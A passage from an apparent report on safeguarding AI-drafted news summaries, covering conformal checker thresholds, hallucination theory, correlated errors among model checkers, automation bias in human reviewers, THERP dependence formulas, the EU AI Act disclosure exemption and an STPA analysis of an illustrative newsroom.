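The newsroom should also choose its comparisons before looking at the results. If it tests 20 unrelated differences, none of them real, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Choosing a checker's threshold

An automated checker that scores each sentence needs a threshold below which it flags the sentence for review. A threshold set too low misses errors, while one set too high flags so many sentences that reviewers save no time. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a way to set the threshold for medical summaries with conformal methods, which use labelled examples to keep the rate of a chosen type of mistake below a chosen limit.

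For unsupported claims, the method works as follows. A powerful AI model labels every sentence in a set of past summaries as supported by its source or not. A cheaper model then scores how well the source supports each sentence, and CARE flags any sentence that scores at or below the threshold. A document counts as a miss if it contains at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. With *m* misses among *n* documents, CARE chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

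(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 300 documents and a limit of 15%, for example, the threshold may leave up to 44 misses. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen document as if it were a miss. The guarantee is that, on average, the probability of a miss in a new document is no higher than *α*.

CARE also marks source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. It limits, with 95% confidence, the average share of each document's omissions that go unmarked. A limit of 15% requires at least 19 labelled documents because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%, the same arithmetic as for a test with no errors. CARE sets the thresholds for importance and for being missing together because a sentence must pass both. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and added the other afterwards, the share of unmarked omissions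 rose to between 19% and 50%.

In tests on five document collections, CARE kept both types of mistake below the 15% limit on average. It flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences, and between 5.7% and 12.8% of documents still contained an unsupported sentence without a flag. Omissions were much harder to control. In the three collections with the longest documents, CARE marked over 60% of the source sentences, so a reviewer would still have to read most of the original. Most of those documents still had at least one unmarked omission, because the guarantee limits the share of omissions that go unmarked but doesn't rule them out.

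In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews. The share of omissions that either the clinician or CARE caught rose from 50% to 79%, with no increase in review time. The share that clinicians caught themselves rose from 50% to 60%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

The guarantee assumes that future documents resemble the labelled ones, and CARE was less reliable when it was applied to another kind of document without resetting the thresholds. The guarantee also covers only what the labelling model classifies as an error. On one collection, 3% of omissions were left unmarked according to the model's labels, but 21% according to one clinician's. Clinicians also disagree with each other. Two clinicians who checked 16 hospital summaries for unsupported sentences agreed on whether there were any in only ten of them. The newsroom's count of nine errors would be open to similar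 disagreement, so two people should label each draft independently.

The limit is an average across all documents, so a 15% miss rate could mean 10% for most documents and 60% for the one in ten that concerns a particular group of patients. CARE therefore gives no assurance about bias unless someone tests each group's documents separately.

A 15% limit on drafts with undetected errors would be useless in the illustrative newsroom, because only 3% of its drafts contain a material error and it could meet the limit without flagging anything. Its present checker already reduces the share of drafts with an undetected error to 1.2%. A limit of 0.5% would be an improvement, but the formula requires at least 199 labelled articles, and with only 199, every error in them would have to be flagged.

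### Whether fabrication is inevitable

The measured error rate may fall as models improve, but some theorists argue that it can never reach zero. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a 2024 proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. The proof starts with a numbered list of every possible language model and a numbered list of questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50, for example, is wrong on question 50 and every question after it. Every model on the list is therefore wrong infinitely often, however its developers trained it. Cossio concludes that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations, so external safeguards and human oversight are essential.

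Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof that hallucinations are inevitable but dispute its practical importance. Infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose a user asks question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but the user asks one of them only about once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be as low as anyone wants.

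Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises correct answers to short questions and returns a blank for anything it hasn't seen. It needs a vast amount of data, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion strings of ten characters. The program would be no use for news, where every article is new, and they don't propose it as a practical tool. They argue that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause must lie in its data or algorithms, because the 2024 proof doesn't establish how often errors occur.

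Narrower guarantees can be more practical. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a tool that suggests responses to cyberattacks. It generates several candidate actions, simulates their outcomes and chooses the one with the shortest expected recovery time. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, more planning time can make the probability of a hallucinated action arbitrarily small.

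Kalai and colleagues make a statistical argument that is more relevant to real models. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. A base model is one that has had only its initial training on a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier version of this result, in which the hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts missing from the training data. That version applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things are true. Neither result sets a minimum for the newsroom's error rate, because the article supplies the facts the tool summarises.

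A model can also avoid a false answer by declining to give one. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some areas of mathematics and logic, no program can avoid all false answers without also declining some questions that have a definite answer. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate real hallucination rates. The case for human review in a newsroom therefore rests on measured errors and the harm they could do, and doesn't depend on a proof that hallucination is inevitable.

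Whether a model declines when it should depends partly on how people score it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A newsroom could make the same mistake when choosing a tool. Suppose one tool declines ten of 300 articles and gets two wrong, while another declines none and gets nine wrong. A newsroom that counts only correct summaries would choose the second tool, which has 291 to the first tool's 288. But an editor can see that ten summaries are missing and write them, and may not notice the second tool's seven extra errors because they look like finished work.

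## Working out how much human review and automated checks protect

The fault tree for the illustrative newsroom assumes that the checker and the editor miss errors independently. With miss rates of 40% and 20%, only 8% of draft errors should get past both when an item goes to an editor. But the editor may relax after seeing a pass mark, and errors that software misses may also be hard for people to spot.

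Even if the editor never relaxes, more errors can be published than the calculation predicts, because some types are harder to catch than others. The split tree assumed that the checker misses 10% of wrong names, dates and numbers, 60% of overstated or misattributed claims, and 90% of omissions. If the editor misses 10%, 20% and 50% of the same three types, the editor's average across all faulty drafts is still 20%. But the checker catches most of the wrong names, dates and numbers, so the errors it passes are mostly the harder types, and the editor misses 30% of those. Published errors rise from 0.97 to 1.2 a day, although the average miss rates of the checker and the editor are unchanged.

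Human reviewers and automated checks are probably both weak at catching omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and AI models on flawed chains of reasoning, and both found missing steps harder to detect than contradictions or inventions. A reader can see and question an invented police search, but has to know the article to notice that "as a witness" is missing.

### The THERP formulas

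Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes one of the field's most widely used methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst estimates *N*, the nominal probability that someone fails at a task taken alone, then judges how closely the task depends on the one before it, considering the two tasks' functions, their locations and the time between them. If the earlier task has failed, the analyst replaces *N* with the result of one of five formulas, chosen according to that level of dependence.

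In the illustrative newsroom, the editor's miss rate for drafts without a pass mark, *N*, is 0.2. The table shows how the results change depending on how much the checker's miss affects the editor.

| Dependence | Formula | Editor misses | Published errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.60 | 1.89 |
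| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 2.80 |

Each formula raises the miss rate from *N* toward certain failure by a fraction of the gap between them, which is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. With high dependence, the newsroom publishes almost twice as many errors as the original tree predicted.

THERP describes one human task following another, so using it when the earlier task is a software check is only an analogy. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that its percentages never had a documented basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades although the handbook recommended revising them. Their own preliminary estimates, from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, ranged from 20% to 100% dependence across eight pairs of actions, but each relied on only one or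 two trials in which both actions failed. The formulas are therefore best used to test how much the result changes with the assumed dependence, rather than to predict the editor's miss rate.

Out of 100 faulty drafts, the checker misses 40, and an editor who is as careful as they would be without the checker misses 20. Even if all 20 were among the checker's 40, the editor would miss only half the errors that the checker had passed. The high-dependence figure of 60% is therefore possible only if seeing the checker's pass mark makes the editor less careful. If the newsroom measured a rate that high, it should look at what the editor sees on the screen as well as at which errors are hard to catch.

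### When the checker resembles the drafting model

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards that the analyst assumed were independent. If the newsroom uses similar AI models to write and check its summaries, a sentence that leads one model to write "charged" instead of "questioned" may also lead the other to accept it. Suppose this raises the checker's miss rate from 0.4 to 0.7, as THERP's high-dependence formula would give. The newsroom then publishes about 1.4 errors a day. If the editor also relaxes and misses errors at the high-dependence rate of 0.6, the newsroom publishes 3.0 errors a day, more than three times the original estimate.

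Whether this adjustment is necessary depends on where the 0.4 came from. If the newsroom measured it on errors its own drafting tool made, the figure already includes any shared weakness. If it came from a vendor's benchmark or from errors staff invented, it probably doesn't.

There is good evidence that language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

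Adding more models does not eliminate errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had models decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither, a task closer to checking a summary. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families was 0.391. Under the formula given earlier for repeat runs, the nine are worth about two independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2). Even when all nine gave the same verdict, it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators in 9% of cases. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so that rate could be lower for clear factual errors.

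A newsroom might still hope to do better by choosing a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims. In one set of results, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

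Suppose the illustrative newsroom adds a second checker that also misses 40% of draft errors. If the two checkers' mistakes were independent, both would miss 16% of draft errors, and the newsroom would publish 0.63 errors a day. With the measured correlations, both would miss about 25% if they came from the same family or 22% if they didn't, giving 0.75 or 0.72 published errors a day. Either is better than the 0.97 with one checker, but choosing the second from another family makes little difference. A more accurate checker would probably help more. The correlations are only a rough guide, because Gorbett and colleagues measured them with classifiers that read the models' internal activations. The models' written answers had a similar average correlation, 0.25. The researchers also note that errors may be more closely related when one model judges text that another has written.

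In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that an AI model had written. Two reviews by that model, without access to the original conversation, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%, which still left more than four errors in ten undetected. This combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model was no better than the original.

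The newsroom can find some of a checker's mistakes without knowing the right answers. It can ask the checker whether an article supports the claim that police charged the councillor, then ask separately whether the article supports the claim that they did not. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about at least one. Gorbett and colleagues used this method and, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared. The method misses errors when a checker consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

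### AI checking AI unnoticed

A newsroom may also have less human review than its workflow diagram shows. In *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) followed four large Norwegian news organisations through the 2025 parliamentary election. They conducted 13 interviews with nine managers and journalists, five of whom were responsible for quizzes or guides that helped voters choose a party. People completed the broadcaster TV2's quiz 918,000 times.

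The quiz maker at the newspaper Dagbladet used two AI systems and double-checked the facts when their answers differed. That method misses any error that both systems make. Colleagues then checked the quiz, but he did not know whether they used AI for this. Reisjå and Løvlie warn that the same AI tool could therefore check its own output without anyone realising. They did not establish that this had happened at Dagbladet, and nine interviewees are too few to show how common it is. But the interviewees generally knew little about how their colleagues used AI, so managers could easily overlook the problem.

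The fault tree's miss rate of 0.2 for the summaries editor assumes that a person compares the draft with the article. If the editor instead pastes both into a chatbot and asks for differences, the review becomes another AI check, which may miss the same errors as the first. An analyst should ask reviewers to show how they check an item instead of asking only whether they do.

### How many errors reviewers miss

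Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Many of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and count how often doctors accept them.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a study of a task similar to the editor's. Primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. If the editor in the illustrative newsroom missed the same share, the newsroom would publish about two errors a day.

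Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to make their review reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

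These results make THERP's high dependence level look realistic. If we use the error rate with correct suggestions as *N*, wrong suggestions moved inexperienced readers about 75% of the way from *N* to certain failure and very experienced readers about 45%, compared with 50% in the formula. These estimates probably overstate the dependence, because readers would have made more errors with no suggestion than with a correct one.

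Training does not seem to keep people from being misled by AI errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound advice from it, and the other received advice with serious planted errors. The group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Part of that difference may be because the sound advice raised the other group's scores.

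Some reviewers do much better. *For the record*, a review of medical note-taking software, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors may be easier to spot because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who oversaw a language model usually identified its fabricated content, and the combination made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses, not counting any they missed.

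A miss rate of 0.2 is therefore possible for a good reviewer with suitable material, but a newsroom shouldn't assume it. The medical results don't transfer directly to news, partly because 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, whereas only about one in 80 of the newsroom's drafts contains an error that the checker has missed. An editor who rarely sees such an error gets little practice in finding one and has little reason to expect one.

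### Time pressure, false alarms and lost skill

The editor in the example has about two and a half minutes for each of the day's 190 draft summaries. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-written note. At that pace, the editor would need more than 14 hours to get through the drafts. A summary may take less time than a medical note, but the comparison suggests that the newsroom should time a careful review before deciding how many drafts to give one person.

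People under pressure tend to check only what looks suspicious. TV2 gave its quiz to a student intern because its experienced political journalists had other work. She would have preferred to do the work manually but didn't have time. She told Reisjå and Løvlie that she asked the AI tool follow-up questions when something looked wrong, but not consistently when everything looked fine. Four or five errors reached the published quiz.

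Warnings can direct editors' attention to the right drafts, but false ones waste their time and reduce their trust in the checker. Six of the newsroom's 200 daily drafts contain an error, and the checker flags 3.6 of them on average. If it also flags 10% of the sound drafts, it produces about 19 false alarms a day, and only 16% of its warnings are real. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how frequent or redundant warnings make medical staff less responsive to important ones, a problem known as alert or alarm fatigue. The fault tree assumes that a warning always stops an error, but if the editor wrongly dismissed one real warning in ten, the newsroom would publish about 0.34 more errors a day. AI agents that repeatedly ask for permission to act cause a similar problem, which the section on rules and monitoring covers.

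Reviewers can also lose the knowledge that makes them useful. One of the AI-generated questions in TV2's quiz used "working capital", a politically loaded phrase in Norway's wealth tax debate. The intern did not recognise it, but an economics journalist did and removed it. Reisjå and Løvlie call this a catch-22, because newsrooms need skilled people to catch AI errors, but relying on AI gives people fewer chances to develop those skills. An editor's miss rate could therefore rise over several years even if the model and the workload stay the same. Their study was too short to measure a decline in skill, but it found that the most experienced quiz maker, at the public broadcaster NRK, used AI least because correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work himself.

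### What makes review more effective

Extra information can help a reviewer decide when to be sceptical. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light averaged ratings from three models from different families, so it could turn green when all three missed an error. The trial also can't show which of the two additions helped.

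*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations of AI advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. These findings suggest giving the editor a quicker way to check the draft instead of the automated checker's reasons for passing it.

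If each sentence of a summary links to the passage that supports it, the editor can compare the two without searching the article. The TV2 intern preferred Google's NotebookLM to her employer's tool because it gave clear references to the party programmes. Links also give the reviewer something specific to check, which the student journalists in the video study lacked when they kept flawed lines in their scripts. However, links can't reveal omissions, because they only cover what the summary includes. For high-risk stories, the editor should therefore read the article and note what the summary must include before seeing the draft and its pass mark.

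A newsroom can measure how well its editors catch errors by planting errors in drafts and blocking those drafts from publication. Editors should know that the test exists but not which drafts are part of it. If half the planted errors are in drafts marked as having passed an automated check and half are in unmarked drafts, the difference in miss rates shows how much less carefully editors check when they see the mark. About 20 errors in each group are enough to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 60%, with 80% power. Distinguishing 20% from 31% takes about 230 in each group. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, including omissions, because a test that contains only misspelt names would make the editors look better than they are. Too many planted errors would make editors unusually alert.

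Sampling by risk puts the most review time into drafts where an error would do the most harm. Suppose 30 of the editor's 190 drafts concern crime, health or product recalls. Spending six minutes on each would take three hours of an eight-hour shift and leave just under two minutes for each of the others. The newsroom would probably miss more minor errors but fewer serious ones. It should also fully check a random sample of the other drafts, or it would never learn that a category it considers safe is producing serious errors.

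### The EU's disclosure exemption

European law gives publishers a reason to document human review. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use AI to generate or alter text to disclose this when the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose it if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

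Under the Act as adopted, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, so a publisher should check the current consolidated text before relying on that date.

In the example newsroom, the exemption would plausibly cover the 190 summaries that an editor reviews each day. The ten breaking-news summaries probably need a label, because no person reviews them and an automated checker is not a human reviewer. It is less clear whether the phone notifications need one. The newsroom could argue that its editorial control over the summary extends to them, but no editor has read the shortened text.

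Article 50(4) does not specify how long a review must take or how many errors it must catch. Publishers have some incentive to interpret the review requirement loosely. An NRK manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that readers tended to become sceptical when they learned that AI was involved. At the start of 2025, all four Norwegian organisations had policies requiring clear labels on AI-assisted content, but labelling became less consistent during the year. Dagbladet dropped its labels because AI now contributed to so many parts of the writing process.

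If an editor approves draft summaries without reading the articles, the newsroom might have a record of human review, but each summary would be about as likely to contain a material error as a breaking-news item that skips the editor. The summaries would also reach readers without a label or an effective check.

Sorrentino and colleagues define editorial authority as a combination of the right to decide, recognised knowledge and responsibility for the result. When a review is only nominal, the model's output in effect determines what the summary says, but the editor's name is still on the approval and the editor remains responsible. In the fault tree, the analyst should set the probability of "editor misses" close to 1 until the newsroom has evidence that its editors find errors.

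## Analysing who controls what with STPA

A fault tree can include a 20% chance that the summaries editor misses an error, but it doesn't explain why a conscientious editor would approve a false summary. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst treats the approval as a decision and works out what the editor would have to believe, or not know, to get it wrong. The same reasoning applies to the software that releases text and to the team that chooses the model.

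Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the system boundary.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each process and what information comes back.
3. Find the circumstances in which giving, withholding or mistiming each decision would create a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why a person or program would take an unsafe control action, or why a correct decision would have no effect.

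The section on scope completed the first step of STPA for the illustrative newsroom and identified five hazards: an unsupported claim in cleared text (H1), missing context (H2), a known error that stays uncorrected (H3), confidential material reaching someone who should not have it (H4), and a passage whose origin nobody can establish (H5).

Nobody seems to have published a full STPA of a newsroom's generative AI system, but *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) proposed the method for software that answers questions about military planning orders. The newsroom, control structure and scenarios below are invented.

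### The newsroom's control structure

A controller is a person, team or program that makes decisions to achieve a goal. In the diagram, controllers with more authority appear higher on the page, command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up. The table gives the same information for the illustrative newsroom.

| Controller | What it directs | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
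| Management | Editors and product team | Staffing, budgets, the rule that breaking news skips the summaries editor | Readership figures, a monthly total of complaints |
| Product team | Drafting tool and checker | Choice of model, prompt, settings, the checker's threshold | Test results, costs, crash reports |
| News editor | Publishing system | Publish or update an article, label it as breaking | The article as readers see it |
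| Summaries editor | Publishing system | Approve, rewrite or reject a summary | The draft, the checker's pass mark or warning, a "published" message |
| Checker | Publishing system, for breaking news only | Pass or warn | Nothing on whether its verdicts were right |
| Publishing system | Drafting tool, website, app and newsletter | Request a draft; release, replace or withdraw text | Finished drafts, confirmation of delivery |

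The generative component is at the bottom of the diagram. It receives an article, a prompt and settings, and it returns a draft.

To find missing feedback, the analyst takes each controller's responsibilities and asks what information the controller needs to meet them. Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's automatic brakes as an example. The brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs a signal that the aircraft is skidding, which wheel-speed sensors can supply. The newsroom's product team has to replace a model that drafts badly, so it needs to know what errors the model makes in daily use. The summaries editor's rewrites would show these errors, but the table contains no route from those rewrites to the product team. Management similarly lacks feedback on the rule it made to let breaking news skip the editor, because its monthly complaints total doesn't separate breaking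 items from the rest.

An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command, not that anyone will follow it. If management tells editors to open every article before approving its summary, the arrow from management to the editors will look the same whether or not they do.

Influence is also different from control. A reader's complaint may lead the standards editor to change a summary, but the reader has no authority over the newsroom. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction for pilots, who can declare an emergency and expect air traffic controllers to respond but don't manage the airspace. They add that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If an analyst wrongly labels a command as feedback, the fourth step should still identify the harm that follows when the command is late or missing.

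Management is in the table because its decisions shape everyone else's. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, criticises hazard analyses that include people only as operators. In one of her examples, a patient in a Tennessee hospital died in 2017 because a nurse gave them the wrong drug. The unit was badly understaffed, and the nurse, who was covering for different parts of the hospital, had less experience of radiology than a specialist. The nurse faced criminal charges, while the managers who had created these conditions did not face the same scrutiny. Engineers had analysed the hazards of the cabinet that dispensed the drug, but nobody had examined the nurse's working conditions as closely. In the newsroom, analysts who start with the summaries editor might recommend more training, but if they start with management, they also have to consider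 who decided that one person could review 190 drafts in a day.

### Unsafe control actions for three decisions

A control action can be unsafe to give or unsafe to omit. It can also be unsafe because it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. The table applies these four tests to three decisions in the illustrative newsroom.

| Decision | Not given | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
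|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries editor approves a summary** | The editor leaves a corrected summary unapproved while the wrong one is still online. (H3) | The editor approves a summary that states an allegation as fact. (H1) | The editor approves a summary after its article has changed. (H1) | The approval stays in force while the tool rewrites the text for phones. (H2) |
| **Publishing system releases text** | The system does not send a correction to a channel that carried the error. (H3) | The system releases a breaking item that has a warning from the checker. (H1) | The system releases a breaking item before the checker has finished. (H1) | The system removes a correction notice before most of the affected readers have seen it. (H3) |
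| **Product team changes the model** | The team keeps a model that it knows drops "alleged" from court reports. (H1) | The team installs a model without testing the checker on its drafts (H1), or without recording the date (H5). | The team installs a model before telling editors how its errors differ. (H1) | The team cuts short the trial of a new model, before it has drafted any court reports. (H1) |

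Each entry needs a context, because no decision in the table is unsafe in itself. The newsroom wants the editor to approve summaries, and approval is dangerous only in some contexts, such as when the summary states an allegation as fact. The context must describe the actual situation, not someone's belief about it. "The editor approves a draft that they think is accurate" would be a poor entry because it assumes one explanation for the approval. The editor may have been careless, rushed or misinformed, and those explanations belong in the fourth step.

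An entry should stay in the analysis even when there is a safeguard elsewhere. For example, Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry for installing an untested model even if an editor reads the drafts, because that safeguard may fail when it is needed and nobody would deliberately design the product team's procedure to depend on it.

The last column applies to approvals because the permission they give has no end. Once a summary is approved, the newsroom treats it as approved from then on, including when the drafting tool shortens it for a phone's lock screen. An analyst might miss this because an approval takes one click, and mark its duration as "not applicable", as Leveson and Thomas do for switching off a brake controller.

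None of the table's entries for these three decisions leads to H4, the exposure of confidential material, because that hazard mainly arises from a fourth decision, when reporters paste notes into their own chatbots. The analyst has to add that decision and test it too. Drawing it in the control structure would also show that management can forbid unapproved chatbots but receives no reliable information about who uses them.

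Inverting each entry gives a constraint on one controller. For example, the product team must not install a model until it has tested the checker on that model's drafts. The next section covers how a newsroom can enforce these constraints.

### A correction that never reaches the phone

At 10:00 a food agency recalls batch 318 of a soft cheese. The newsroom reports the recall, and the news editor does not label the story as breaking. The drafting tool writes an accurate summary, the checker passes it and the summaries editor approves it. The app then sends a notification: "Soft cheese recalled: do not eat batch 318."

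At 11:30 the agency announces that it gave the wrong number and that the contaminated batch is 381. The reporter corrects the article within five minutes. Suppose that, after the earlier case of the outdated copy, the newsroom made any change to an article trigger a new draft. The tool writes one, the checker compares it with the corrected article, and the editor approves it. By 11:45 the website and the app's news page show the right number, and the editor's screen shows "published".

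The notification with the wrong batch number is still on thousands of phones. A reader who saw it at 10:15 looks in the fridge, finds cheese from batch 381 and eats it.

Nothing in the newsroom failed. The publishing system replaced the text on the website and in the app, as its designers intended. They had limited it to one notification per article so that minor edits wouldn't disturb readers. The reporter and the editor both acted quickly and correctly.

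The table of unsafe control actions lists this as the publishing system not sending a correction to a channel that carried the error. Working backwards, the analyst finds that the system keeps no record of which version of an article each notification came from, so when the article changes, it cannot detect that phones still show a dangerous instruction. The editor could have sent a correction by hand but saw "published" and reasonably assumed it covered every channel.

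For the editor, the same events are a correct decision that took effect in only some of the places it should have. STPA covers both possibilities, because its fourth step includes correct commands that people carry out badly or not at all. It doesn't matter much which heading the analyst chooses, as long as the scenario appears under one.

Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake at this stage is to list single causes instead of writing a scenario. "No correction signal to phones" is a true cause, but it omits the misleading "published" message and the sensible reason for sending only one notification. An engineer who saw only the short version might make the system send a notification after every change. Readers would soon turn notifications off, and the next recall would not reach them. The system needs to send a correction when a change affects safety advice or an allegation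 against someone. A person or program has to judge which changes qualify, and the analyst has to test this new decision in the same four ways.

### An editor who knows the old model

Controllers act on their beliefs about what they control. In STPA, these beliefs are called a process model or, for a person, a mental model. A belief can be wrong because the controller receives false information, misreads or ignores correct information, gets it too late, or has no way to get it.

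Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, so they applied high engine power, which would have slowed the aircraft if the reversers had deployed. Instead, it drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

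The summaries editor can be in a similar position after a model update. Over six months, the editor has learned that the drafting tool's most common mistakes are wrong names, dates and numbers. The editor has about two and a half minutes for each draft, so checks those first. The product team installs a new model that makes fewer of these mistakes but more often changes "may have known" to "knew".

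During the first week, the number of drafts reaching the editor with a wrong name, date or number falls from about three a day to about one, and the editor wrongly concludes that the tool has improved. On Friday a draft states that the councillor knew about the missing money, although in the article the opposition leader only suspects it. The checker passes the draft because the product team tested the checker only on names and numbers. The editor confirms the councillor's name and the date, then approves the draft.

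One unsafe control action is the editor approving a summary that states an allegation as fact. The editor made the checks that had worked for six months, so carelessness would be a poor explanation. The analyst has to continue until it is clear why the editor's beliefs were out of date. Here, the product team's procedure requires it to warn editors only if the overall error rate rises, and the rate fell, so no warning was required.

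| Type of draft error | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, date or number | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Overstated certainty or wrong attribution | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Missing context | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All types | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The old model's figures and the checker's miss rates come from the split fault tree. At those rates, published drafting errors would rise from 576 to about 730 in 1,000 days, because the checker misses 60% of overstated claims but only 10% of wrong names, dates and numbers. If the editor's habits also lead them to miss 40% of overstated claims instead of 20%, the total would be about 1,120, nearly double the old model's, even though the product team had installed a model with a better score.

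STPA did not produce these numbers, and the analyst could have written the scenario without them, but they show how the two methods can work together. The scenario shows that the editor's miss rate may depend on the model, whereas the original fault tree treated the two as independent. The analyst can then use the tree to estimate how much that dependence could increase the risk.

The second gap is in the information that reaches the product team. If the team saw the editor's rewrites each week, it might notice that certain kinds of correction were becoming more common. At present it has only its own tests, which led it to think the new model was better.

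### Adapting STPA to AI

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis warning system and text-to-image tools described earlier, and to an automated insulin pump. They concluded that the four steps carry over to AI but that analysts have to interpret them differently. Some of their findings apply directly to the newsroom.

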